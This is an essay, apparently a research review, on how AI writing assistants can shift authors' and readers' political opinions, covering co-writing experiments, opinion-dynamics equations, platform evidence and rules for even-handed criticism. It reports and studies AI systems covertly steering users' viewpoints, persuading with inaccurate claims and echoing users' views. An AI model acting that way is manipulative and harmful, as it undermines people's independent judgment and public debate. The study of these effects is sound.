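Dissonance seems the weakest explanation for why most of Bhat's writers changed their beliefs. They felt free to refuse suggestions, as the theory requires, but they mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, or at least didn't disagree with, so they had little to feel uncomfortable about. Dissonance may matter more for an author who approves a paragraph in a hurry and later has to defend it.

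Jakesch and colleagues leaned towards self-perception as the explanation. They doubted that new arguments had convinced people, partly because the writing was slanted from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build gradually. The early slant isn't strong evidence about belief, because the first sentence could already contain suggested words that the writer had accepted, and the researchers measured attitudes only once, at the end.

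Further experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could show people biased suggestions on one topic while they write about another. Biased scanning predicts that attitudes on the first topic would still shift. The other two explanations don't predict this, because the authors would have written nothing on that topic. Researchers could also have authors list arguments for the opposite side before the survey, which should shrink the shift if it came from arguments being easy to recall. If biased scanning is the cause, the remedy is for assistants to show authors both sides' arguments, but if it is self-perception, it would help more to have authors write down their position before they see any suggestions.

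### Is this just persuasion?

A columnist who favours free buses, reads a good argument for a trial and changes their mind has done nothing wrong, and neither has whoever supplied the argument. Human editors often supply such arguments, and an author whose opinions could never change during editing would be a worse author. On this view, the experiments show that people who read arguments for one side move towards it, which psychologists already knew, and calling it manipulation when a machine supplies the argument is prejudice about the source. The failure of the warnings also fits this account, because an argument doesn't get worse when you learn that a biased party made it. A participant who heard about the bias and kept the new opinion may have thought the argument was sound.

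The arguments changed authors' opinions less when they appeared in a list than when they appeared at the cursor, so some of the shift came from how they were presented. This comparison is the main reply to the objection that the arguments alone were responsible.

This reply is good but not conclusive. The autocomplete group saw the arguments repeatedly, fitted to their own sentences, while they were concentrating on the subject. The list group saw them once, beforehand, and may have skimmed them. Paying more attention to an argument is usually a better way to be persuaded. The autocomplete group may also have seen more material in total. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that chatbots also persuaded people more in conversation than with a single 200-word message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,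 2026) attributes most of a chatbot's advantage over human debaters to the number of factual claims it could include. When the researchers limited the chatbot to human speed and message length, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

However, the same study makes it harder to see this persuasion as careful weighing of evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. If people had been moving towards the better-supported conclusion, accurate claims should have been more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

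Low awareness is the stronger part of the reply. Someone who reads a leaflet from a campaign for bus fares knows that it leaves out the other side, and can allow for that. Three quarters of the people with AI help thought the suggestions were balanced, so they had no reason to allow for a slant. This was viewpoint steering, whether or not the arguments were good, because the authors had asked for help finishing their sentences, not for one side's case. That holds even though people are often poor judges of what persuaded them, and nobody would discard every opinion they picked up without noticing. An author who asks for objections and is convinced by one has had a different experience, even if they end up with the same opinion.

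The warned participants are harder to classify because they knew about the bias. They may have judged the arguments on their merits, as defenders of ordinary persuasion would say. But someone who learns that they have heard only one side has a reason to become a little less sure, and on average the warned participants were swayed no less than the others.

### Models without hidden instructions

In all these experiments, the researchers made the assistant take a side. In the 2023 study, 86 per cent of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended view. The slant in an ordinary assistant is usually weaker and less consistent. A slant is also harder to sustain when the author has a clear position. During early tests, GPT-3 followed participants who argued strongly for the other side, despite its hidden instruction, so Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second instruction just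 before the participant's latest sentence. Without such instructions, autocomplete may mostly take an author's argument further in the same direction. That might harden the author's opinion, but none of these experiments measured this.

The best evidence on unprompted bias comes from chat, and it is a null result. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with language models. For each topic, they chose models whose own answers were among the most conservative or most liberal. They instructed some models to argue a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

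Telling a model to argue a side increased its influence by 10.6 percentage points. Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points), and the data ruled out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Comparing conservative models with liberal ones would miss a shift that both caused in the same direction, but neither kind differed from a baseline of people who had a balanced conversation or none.

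This is reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question for writing assistants. The conversations lasted three minutes, and some participants never typed anything. Afterwards, participants could only support or oppose each proposal, so a change from firm to lukewarm support would not have shown up. They also weren't writing in their own name, which two of the three explanations depend on.

Another experiment hints at an effect on less familiar questions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans gave opinions on deliberately obscure political topics before and after talking to a liberal, conservative or supposedly neutral model. The researchers had not expected the neutral model to have an effect, but people who talked to it moved in a liberal direction. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't talk to a model, so the shift might have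 come from thinking about an unfamiliar subject for a few minutes. It might also mean that a model's ordinary slant has the most influence on subjects people know little about. A columnist who writes weekly on whatever is in the news will often have to write about such subjects.

### Authors with firm opinions

Most opinion writers care more about their subject than survey participants do. The 2024 study is a weak test of whether this makes them harder to influence, because its topics were obscure, and even a committed Republican may have no opinion on a proposal they've never heard of. On topics that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans became less supportive after talking to the conservative model. Strong party loyalty therefore did not stop the model from changing people's opinions on a question that was new to them.

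On more familiar topics, Aldahoul and colleagues found that models had about six points less effect when they argued against a participant's own party. This contradicted the researchers' prediction and what their pilot had suggested, so they want the finding replicated before anyone relies on it. Sustained argument can also change the minds of people who oppose a policy. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of such people supported the policy after an AI tried to persuade them in conversation, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to various groups of humans.

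None of these participants had spent years on the subject or published an opinion that readers might hold them to. Expertise and reputation probably make a columnist harder to sway, and the 2023 finding that opponents accepted fewer suggestions is consistent with this. But suggestions could still change part of an expert's position. For example, an author could keep supporting free buses but pick up a new view about who should pay for them.

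### Months later

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, and there appears to be no published follow-up on how long attitude shifts caused by co-writing last. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a median of ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale had shrunk to 1.9.

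If co-writing shifts faded at that rate, a shift of half a point on a five-point scale would shrink to about 0.07 after ten months, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves. But a column usually appears within days, when most of the shift may remain, and the published version doesn't change as the shift fades. Its author may then have to defend it to readers and editors, which would reinforce the new opinion in a way that answering a survey doesn't. The experiments also involved a single session, whereas a columnist may use the same assistant every week. Repeated small shifts might add up, or the author might get used to the suggestions and start ignoring them. Nobody seems to have tested which happens.

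No independent team appears to have published an attempt to replicate the effect of autocomplete on attitudes. Jakesch and Naaman worked on all three main studies. The effect has appeared on six topics and with three generations of model, which makes a fluke unlikely, but an independent replication could still show that it depends on some detail of their software. All three models are now old. A current one would probably write more convincing suggestions, though it might not follow an instruction to slant them.

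### Authors who already have a draft

The participants in these experiments started with an empty text box, but someone who asks for an edit has usually finished thinking, at least for the moment, so the assistant can't interrupt the search for something to say. Each of the three explanations also gives some reason to expect a smaller effect on authors who have a draft. They can infer their opinion from their own words, they have already thought of their own arguments, and a sentence that contradicts their view will stand out more on a page that expresses it.

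The writers in Röttger's study came closer to this situation, since they already had a paragraph of their own, but the researchers did not check whether the writers' attitudes had changed. An author who approves and publishes a firmer paragraph might come to hold the firmer opinion, as self-perception theory would predict. This is a guess, and no one has measured how rewriting affects authors' beliefs.

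Criticism deserves at least as much attention as autocomplete, because a list of objections that all come from one side could bring that side's case to mind just as effectively. The experiment on standardised testing is somewhat reassuring, because a list moved people less than suggestions at the cursor. But the people who read the list weren't revising a draft of their own. A columnist has to decide what to do about each objection, which takes more thought than reading a list.

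Making authors think harder about each suggestion seems to help them choose. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which students revising academic work had to justify in writing why they accepted or rejected each AI suggestion. They became more selective and better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, although some wrote perfunctory reasons and others lacked the knowledge to judge. The experiment did not examine the political direction of the suggestions, so an author who had to justify each change might still accept a string of sound suggestions that all favoured one side.

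Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI for help. "At least I know that the seed is mine," he told Science News, referring to the idea. His team's experiments didn't test this precaution, but it gives him a record of what he thought before he saw any suggestions.

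## How small edits add up across many writers

Writing down an opinion before opening the assistant protects one author, but it doesn't change what that author reads, some of which the same assistant may have edited.

Suppose an assistant moves a column from 0.50 to 0.52 on the scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). No reader would notice. A human editor with strong views might move a column by 0.1. But if ten thousand human editors each do this in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel out, and the average column typically moves by about 0.001. If ten thousand authors use the same assistant, every column moves by 0.02 in the same direction, so the average also moves by 0.02. The real difference is smaller because human editors at one newspaper often share a lean, but no newspaper edits as many texts as a popular assistant does.

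### From one edit to a settled opinion

Readers also write, so a shift can reinforce itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured the bias in edited posts, also modeled mathematically what could happen when people read one another's edited posts and adjust their views. They adapted equations Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and never entirely gives it up. In every round, they update it:

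new opinion = λ × (own initial opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average opinion in the posts they read)

The weight λ (lambda) is the person's stubbornness. The average can give some people's posts more weight than others'. Without AI, each post expresses exactly what its author thinks. With AI, an author whose opinion is x publishes a post that expresses

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The assistant's neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion that its edits leave unchanged, and m is the share of the author's own opinion that survives the edit. The neutral point need not be an undecided opinion. If ν is 0.7, the assistant leaves a mildly favourable post alone and makes an undecided one slightly more favourable. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and always holds the opinion ν.

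Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7. One edit moves a post to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Opinion settles when another round no longer changes it, so the settled opinion x must satisfy

x = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9x + 0.07)

x = 0.199 + 0.63x

x = 0.199 / 0.37 ≈ 0.538

Opinion reaches only 0.514 in the first round, because people keep some of their initial view. In the next round, the assistant edits posts by people whose views have already shifted, and opinion rises to 0.523, then 0.528. About 90 per cent of the movement happens in the first five rounds. In total, opinion moves by 0.038, almost twice the shift from one edit. The posts settle at 0.554, so anyone judging public opinion from them would overestimate how far it had moved.

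If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the final shift divided by the shift from one edit is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is 0.7 / 0.37, or 1.89, in the example. The ratio exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m at 0.9, that means λ must be below about 0.47. If λ were 0.6, opinion would settle at 0.5125, and the network would have shrunk the assistant's bias instead of amplifying it.

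A higher ratio doesn't mean a larger effect. An assistant with m = 0.5 would move posts from 0.5 to 0.6 at once and opinion to about 0.608. The ratio is barely above 1, but the shift is nearly three times as large as in the first example.

### Simulations on real networks

Real people differ in their opinions, stubbornness and contacts, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter data covered about 81,000 accounts and 1.8 million follower links. The researchers used the real links but drew users' opinions at random, around 0.75 for supporters and 0.25 for opponents. They replaced the straight-line formula for f with curves fitted to gemma-3-12b's edits on each topic. A random share of users always posted through the AI, and the rest never did.

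In the main simulation on abortion, 40 per cent of users started in favour. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side for all 100 rounds. The more users whose writing the AI edited, the further the average moved towards "in favour". Opinion also tended to shift further on topics where gemma-3-12b's edits were more biased. The effect was strongest when users were easily influenced, and when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

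The largest shift was 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit, but that is not a forecast for a typical network. In the straight-line version, a ratio that high is possible only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, which means people give roughly nine tenths or more of the weight to what others post. That limit doesn't necessarily apply to the fitted curves.

When only some authors use the assistant, the effect is weaker but still extends to people who don't use it. In the worked example, if a random 60 per cent of authors used the assistant and everyone read the same mix of posts, opinion would settle at about 0.525. Non-users would shift as much as users, because in these equations opinions change only through reading. The equations leave out the effect of suggestions on the person writing, which would add to the shift among users.

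At low levels of use, opinion shifts very little. The detector that Russell and colleagues used flagged 4.5 per cent of recent opinion pieces, which is probably an undercount. At that share, opinion in the example would settle at 0.502.

Who uses the AI also matters, though it isn't clear how. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a version in which people with stronger opinions were less likely to use it. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction, even though fewer edits should mean a smaller shift. They don't explain this result.

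### What the equations leave out

A single number can't represent everything an edit might change. A resident who wants free buses for pensioners now and one who wants them for everybody eventually might both score 0.7, and an edit that turned one position into the other would not change the score. The equations also treat every favourable post as making its readers more favourable, though a bad argument for free buses might put them off.

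*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) describes simulations in which AI agents exchanged arguments in words. On vaccine mandates, the agents drifted towards support even when the researchers had included no biased agents, apparently because of a bias in the underlying language model. This is a reason to doubt that a debate can be represented by numbers, but it isn't evidence of how the public would respond, because the agents were not people.

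*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes a rough laboratory parallel to the neutral point. Researchers passed texts through chains of 100 AI relays, each told to share the important parts with the next. Texts that began with different levels of certainty, emotion and balance converged on moderate confidence and muted feeling. Repeated AI processing can therefore pull different texts towards one point, but in this experiment it mainly affected tone and certainty, and no human author restored what was lost.

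Another assumption is that readers take each post at face value. Readers who suspect AI might discount what they read, which would have much the same effect as a higher λ. Some authors evidently fear that reaction. LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said its tool for polishing posts was less popular than he had expected and blamed the risk of a backlash, according to Entrepreneur. In July 2026 LinkedIn announced that it was replacing the tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). But people often don't discount AI text when nothing identifies it as AI. Ghafouri and Ferrara's readers found the relayed texts more credible than the originals, and Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than unaided ones.

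The argument from scale depends most on the assumption that everyone uses the same assistant, or several that lean the same way. If half the writers in the example used an assistant with ν = 0.7 and half used one with ν = 0.3, the pulls would cancel and opinion would stay at 0.5. Competition between developers provides limited protection, because the models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested leaned the same way on most topics.

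A platform that builds one assistant into its own pages removes even that variety and can change the assistant's lean for everyone at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined X's "Explain this post" button, which has the AI system Grok add context to other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half from each side, and had another model classify Grok's claims. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post's side and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. When the researchers removed one guideline, to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, they could no longer statistically detect either imbalance. The button explains posts instead of editing them, but the equations represent both as a change in what readers perceive.

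The equations include no other influences, but real people also respond to elections, bus strikes and their own experience of waiting in the rain. Such events could easily obscure a shift of 0.038. But news pushes opinion in different directions from month to month, while a biased assistant keeps pushing the same way, so its effect might still show up in a long-run average.

The theory has some support, but mostly in settings unlike a national debate. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) notes that experiments have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen equations for small and medium-sized groups. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) points out that people online encounter opinions indirectly, through posts and shares that can linger and conflict.

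Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models related to the Friedkin–Johnsen equations to early waves of the European Social Survey and tried to predict later ones. All four failed, and most fitted the early data best with settings that predicted no change in opinion. The study did not include the Friedkin–Johnsen equations themselves, which may do better, but that would need to be tested.

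The equations fit newspaper columns less well than social media posts. Most readers of a column never publish a reply, which weakens the feedback loop that almost doubled the shift in the example. The shift is therefore closer to that of the first round, when opinion moved from 0.5 to 0.514.

### Evidence from real platforms

Change.org, a petition website, provides the best field evidence that one assistant can change many people's writing in the same direction. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia.

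By one estimate, the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people who had access to it. The median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49 per cent, and the average similarity between petitions rose by 23 per cent. Independent raters judged the later petitions better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract a comment. Among people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards, the second had 25 per cent lower odds of getting a comment, though second petitions tended to do worse anyway.

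Petition text that raters found more persuasive did not win more support. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the polish may have been superficial, that readers may have suspected AI, or that authors may have cared less about petitions they hadn't written and shared them less. The researchers did not measure the petitions' stance or readers' attitudes, and the result should make anyone cautious about inferring changed minds from edited texts.

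Evidence from Reddit is harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release, using the same months a year earlier as a baseline. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while the tone grew more civil. The researchers attribute the polarisation to AI-assisted comments that echoed the post they answered. This conflicts with a model in which assistants pull all writers toward a single neutral point, since that should draw the two sides together. To model an assistant that agrees with whoever is speaking, ν would have to differ for each conversation.

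Wang and colleagues could not observe who used AI. For their analysis of echoing, they counted the 30 per cent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. That share is surely far too high for ChatGPT's first three months, although they report that other cut-offs gave similar results.

Comparisons of writing before and after an AI tool's release can easily mislead. In August 2026, Liu reported that conservatives on two Reddit forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026). The original measure gave higher similarity scores to longer comments. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter for years and then stopped shrinking, which looked like a sudden change in similarity. After correcting for length across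 six million comments, Liu found no reliable difference between the two groups, and ChatGPT's release date stood out no more than most of the two thousand other dates tested.

Petitions on Change.org also became much longer, which might explain part of their increased similarity. Liu's null result doesn't rule out an effect on opinion, since people's views can shift toward one side without their writing becoming more alike.

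No field study has traced biased edits all the way to their effect on readers' attitudes. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a live platform. Change.org's staggered launch would have been a good opportunity for such a study if anyone had surveyed petition readers in Britain and Australia during those eleven weeks.

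## Whether to flag weak arguments equally on both sides

An assistant that only comments on drafts can also push many authors toward the same view by objecting to one side's arguments more readily than the other's. But even an unbiased assistant might object to one side more often if that side's drafts contained more mistakes.

Fair criticism could mean any of five rules. The assistant could criticise only when asked, give both sides the same number of criticisms, hold both to the same standards, flag more weak arguments where the evidence is worse, or press hardest on the view that most readers or the model itself would favour.

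### Speaking only when asked

Under the first rule, an assistant asked to check the spelling in a column about whether buses should be free corrects the spelling and doesn't comment on the argument. One reason for this rule is that the column belongs to the author, who will take the blame for a bad argument and may already know its weak points. Another is that the assistant can't steer the author with objections it doesn't raise.

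People can't ask about mistakes they don't know they have made. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, treats correcting misinformation as part of that support, because someone who acts on a false belief may defeat their own goals. In these tests, a simulated user sends a paragraph containing one falsehood, with no explicit request, and the assistant should point out the falsehood anyway. An author who wants to win an argument about bus fares would presumably rather hear about a wrong figure from an assistant than from an opponent.

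In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) imagines a world where only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A smoker with lung cancer complains that nobody told him, and his doctor replies, "you never asked". Tillson thinks we would rightly blame the doctor, and infers a duty to volunteer the truth when being wrong about it would do serious harm. A column recommending a dangerous home remedy would meet that test, but a wrong bus fare would not, so the case for mentioning the error depends on what the author and readers would want.

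Keeping quiet can also favour a side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that inaction implicitly helps whichever side is already stronger. The rule also doesn't help when an author asks for criticism, as anyone using a coach like Ember would, so the assistant then needs another rule for deciding what to criticise.

### Equal totals or equal standards

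*Equal totals* means both sides receive the same number of criticisms. *Equal standards* means the assistant is equally likely to flag a given flaw whichever side the argument supports. An assistant can't follow both rules if one side's drafts contain more flaws, though many people would expect an unbiased assistant to do so.

Suppose 100 authors on each side of a question submit an essay. 40 essays on side A and 25 on side B contain a flaw. The assistant catches 80 per cent of the flawed essays on each side and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones.

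| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed essays | 40 | 25 |
| Sound essays | 60 | 75 |
| Correct flags | 32 | 20 |
| False flags | 12 | 15 |
| All flags | 44 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 73% | 57% |

The assistant treated both sides alike, but side A received nine more flags than the other side. Dropping nine correct flags on side A would equalise the totals, but the assistant would then catch only 23 of that side's 40 flawed essays, or 57.5 per cent. If authors fix every flaw the assistant points out, side A would publish 17 flawed essays instead of 8.

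To equalise the totals, the assistant could drop nine of its 44 flags on side A. Dropping them at random would lose six or seven correct flags on average and cut detection on that side to about 64 per cent. Dropping nine false flags would be better, but an assistant that could identify its false flags would drop all of them, on both sides. Adding nine flags on side B instead would raise the share of sound essays wrongly flagged there from 20 to 32 per cent if all nine went to sound essays. A coach that returned exactly three criticisms of every draft would have equal totals automatically, but it would have to pad its comments on the good drafts and cut short its comments on the bad ones.

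A serious argument for giving both sides the same number of flags is that anyone can check the totals by counting. Checking for equal standards requires first deciding which essays are flawed, so authors on side A, who receive a quarter more flags, can't easily tell whether their side argues worse or the assistant is biased. If they stop trusting the assistant, they lose its help altogether.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, so they look for the answer that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. In their survey of 7,434 Americans on 20 divisive issues, the answer that most often met this standard gave one short paragraph to each side. Approval of such answers differed between the sides by less than 5 per cent on average. But their definition covers only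 disputes about values, and participants rated answers to questions rather than criticism of their own drafts, about which they may be less even-handed.

The best argument for equal standards is that each author gets the same treatment they would have got for arguing the opposite. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their position in society, so they can't tailor the principles to their advantage. Stray and colleagues use this test to support equal approval, but it also seems to favour equal standards over equal totals. An author who wanted to hear about their mistakes, but didn't know which side they would be on, would not choose a rule that might leave them on the side where the assistant misses four flaws in ten.

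The main objection to equal standards is that somebody has to decide what counts as a flaw. If that definition favours one side, applying it evenly won't make the result fair.

### The same conflict in the courts

Researchers who study software that predicts which defendants will reoffend ran into this problem some years ago. They call equal totals "statistical parity". Their nearest equivalent of equal standards is "equalized odds", which requires the detection rate and the false-alarm rate each to be the same for both groups. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that when equalized odds holds,

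difference in flag rates = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × (difference in flaw rates)

For the essays, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.09, or nine flags per hundred essays. If the flaw rates differ, the totals can be equal only when the assistant flags sound essays as often as flawed ones, which makes its flags worthless. A perfect critic would flag 40 essays on side A and 25 on side B, so the gap would grow from nine to fifteen as the assistant became more accurate. A developer who judged it by totals would think it was becoming more biased.

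An author might also want flags to be equally reliable on both sides. In the example, a flag is correct 73 per cent of the time on side A but only 57 per cent on side B, because side B has more sound essays to flag by mistake. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect predictor can't have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates. To make side B's flags as reliable as side A's while still catching 80 per cent of flaws, the assistant would have to wrongly flag only 10 per cent of side B's sound essays. A sound essay on side A would then be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one on side B.

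*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for predictions expressed as probabilities, except when prediction is perfect or the underlying rates are equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a newspaper couldn't avoid it by replacing the software with human editors.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict by applying one condition to the scores and the other to the yes-or-no decisions. An assistant could estimate how likely each comment is to be right, using probabilities that mean the same thing on both sides, and separately choose which comments to show so that the error rates match. Authors on side B could then see that many of their flags were doubtful. But the assistant might have to show a comment to one author and withhold one equally likely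 to be right from another, and the totals would still be unequal.

A false label harms a defendant far more than an author, who can ignore a bad comment. Chouldechova points out that some risk tools exist to direct help to the people they label high-risk, which makes the label more like a benefit than a penalty. A correct comment on a draft is also a benefit, even when it is unwelcome. If an assistant flagged the same number of arguments on both sides, it would protect side A's authors from criticism by withholding help from the ones who need it.

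### Unequal totals on a real platform

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, shows that one standard applied to everyone can flag one side more often. Users propose notes correcting misleading posts, and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree rate it so. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They found 2.3 times as many helpful notes on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats, even though Democrats posted more. The number of proposed notes would have been a poor guide to who was misleading people. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were rated helpful.

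Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, studied about 9,000 Twitter users. Those who had shared a Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were later 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those who had shared a Biden one. They had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Mosleh and his colleagues conclude that unequal sanctions are not evidence of bias in either direction, though their data can't rule bias out.

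These studies show that totals can be unequal even when the judge isn't partisan, but they don't show which side writes worse opinion columns. Sharing a false story is different from arguing badly, the users studied were not typical Americans, and the side with more flaws may change from one question to the next. A developer therefore can't use these figures to decide how many flags each side should get.

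### Treating the sides differently on purpose

The fourth rule, to flag more where the evidence is worse, can mean two things. It could mean that the assistant should tell an author when a claim contradicts good evidence. Equal standards already require this, because contradicting good evidence is a flaw on either side. The rule could also mean that the assistant should be more suspicious of a whole side because its case is generally weaker, which goes beyond equal standards.

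There is a respectable argument for being more suspicious of the side whose essays are more often flawed. If 40 per cent of side A's essays are flawed and only 25 per cent of side B's, a doubtful passage on side A is more likely to be a real mistake, just as a positive medical test is more likely to be right where the disease is common. Suppose the assistant lowers its threshold for side A, so that it catches 90 per cent of the flawed essays and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 side A essays, it then flags 54, of which 36 are flawed and 18 are sound. That is four more flawed essays and six more sound ones than it flagged before, which could be a worthwhile tradeoff for readers who would otherwise have been misled.

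Flagging side A more strictly because it tends to argue worse is bad for careful authors on that side, whose risk of a false flag rises from 20 to 30 per cent because of what other people wrote. It also requires the assistant to judge which side argues worse, and on a contested question that is close to judging who is right.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) usefully distinguishes whether someone would plausibly make an argument, how credible that person is and how strong the argument is. Models sometimes give a single score for all three. Loi thinks assistants should sometimes take the source into account. If an author writes that they have driven the number 9 bus for twenty years and that ticket checks delay every journey, their experience is evidence for the claim about delays, but it has no bearing on whether the cost of a car park can be compared with a year's fares. Loi wants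 assistants to be open about any attention they pay to sources and to treat all positions the same way, which would rule out general suspicion of one side.

The fifth rule is to press hardest on the favoured view. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's advice to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". An author who agrees with the readers and the assistant is the least likely to meet opposing views in that form. In the first autocomplete experiment, people who agreed with the assistant were also less likely to notice its slant.

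But a view can be popular because it is right. Under this rule, a column explaining that vaccines don't cause autism would face harsher criticism than one arguing that they do. The rule also requires knowing which view to criticize more harshly, but readers of different newspapers may disagree, and a model's lean can vary by topic. Stray and colleagues found that most models' default answers leaned liberal, and *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models were more receptive to left-leaning users, but neither finding shows how a given assistant will treat a column about buses.

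A modest version of the rule is easier to defend. Suppose tests show that an assistant catches 80 per cent of the flaws in arguments it opposes but only 60 per cent in arguments it favours. Having it check the arguments it favours more closely, until it catches 80 per cent of their flaws too, would restore equal standards. Any further scrutiny would penalise authors for agreeing with the assistant.

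### Five things that might be flaws

The worked example starts from the assumption that 40 essays on one side were flawed. In practice, people who disagree about free buses may also disagree about which essays are flawed. How much they disagree depends on the kind of flaw.

| Possible flaw | Example | What the coach can do without taking sides |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "Fares raise less than a tenth of costs", when the accounts show 14 per cent | Correct it and name the source |
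| Invalid inference | "The council paid for a car park, so it can pay for free buses" | Explain the gap, and ask whether the author has left out a step |
| Missing evidence | "Drivers will leave their cars at home" | Ask for a source, if it would ask the other side too |
| Unanswered objection | The column doesn't mention what would replace the fares | Predict what a critic will say |
| Disputed value | "Getting to work should cost nobody anything" | Leave it alone |

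Factual errors are the safest to flag, though an assistant that checked only one side's figures could still steer authors with perfectly accurate corrections.

Invalid inferences are nearly as safe to flag, because the coach can test the form of an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Comparing a one-off expense with a yearly one is misleading whether it supports free buses or fares. But columnists leave out steps that they expect readers to supply. "Fares fall hardest on the poor, so we should scrap them" is invalid as it stands, but becomes much stronger if the reader accepts that public services should not burden the poor. The coach applies a double standard if it supplies the missing step for one side but flags its absence for the other.

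It is hard to decide how much evidence a claim needs. People ask for less proof of what they already find plausible, and the two sides of a contested question find different things plausible. In an essay on public transport, an assistant might accept "drivers will leave their cars at home" as common sense but ask for a study to support "the new passengers will be people who used to walk". It can avoid this by asking for a source whenever a forecast is specific enough for research to test, however obvious the forecast seems.

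No author can answer every objection in an 800-word column, so the assistant has to choose which to raise, and that choice can steer the author. Tillson notes that a teacher who challenges one pupil's comment and lets another's pass may be directing the class without asserting anything. An assistant would steer authors in the same way if it always raised the cost with those who favor free buses but never raised the hardship of fares with those who favor charging.

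A value the coach doesn't share isn't a flaw. The coach can still point out when two of the author's own values contradict each other, for example if a columnist writes that nobody should pay to get to work and later in the same column proposes higher parking charges for commuters. The author may have a good reason for the difference, so the coach should phrase the comment as a question.

These distinctions also affect how to measure fairness. Suppose an assistant catches 90 per cent of factual errors and 60 per cent of unsupported forecasts, on both sides. If 30 of side A's 40 flawed essays contain factual errors and the other 10 contain unsupported forecasts, it will catch about 83 per cent of them. If 5 of side B's 25 contain factual errors and 20 contain unsupported forecasts, it will catch 66 per cent. The assistant looks biased overall, although it catches each kind of flaw at the same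 rate on both sides. A fair comparison needs the same flaw on both sides. A *mirrored pair* provides this by using two drafts that argue for opposite sides but are as alike as possible in form and quality.

### When a question is settled

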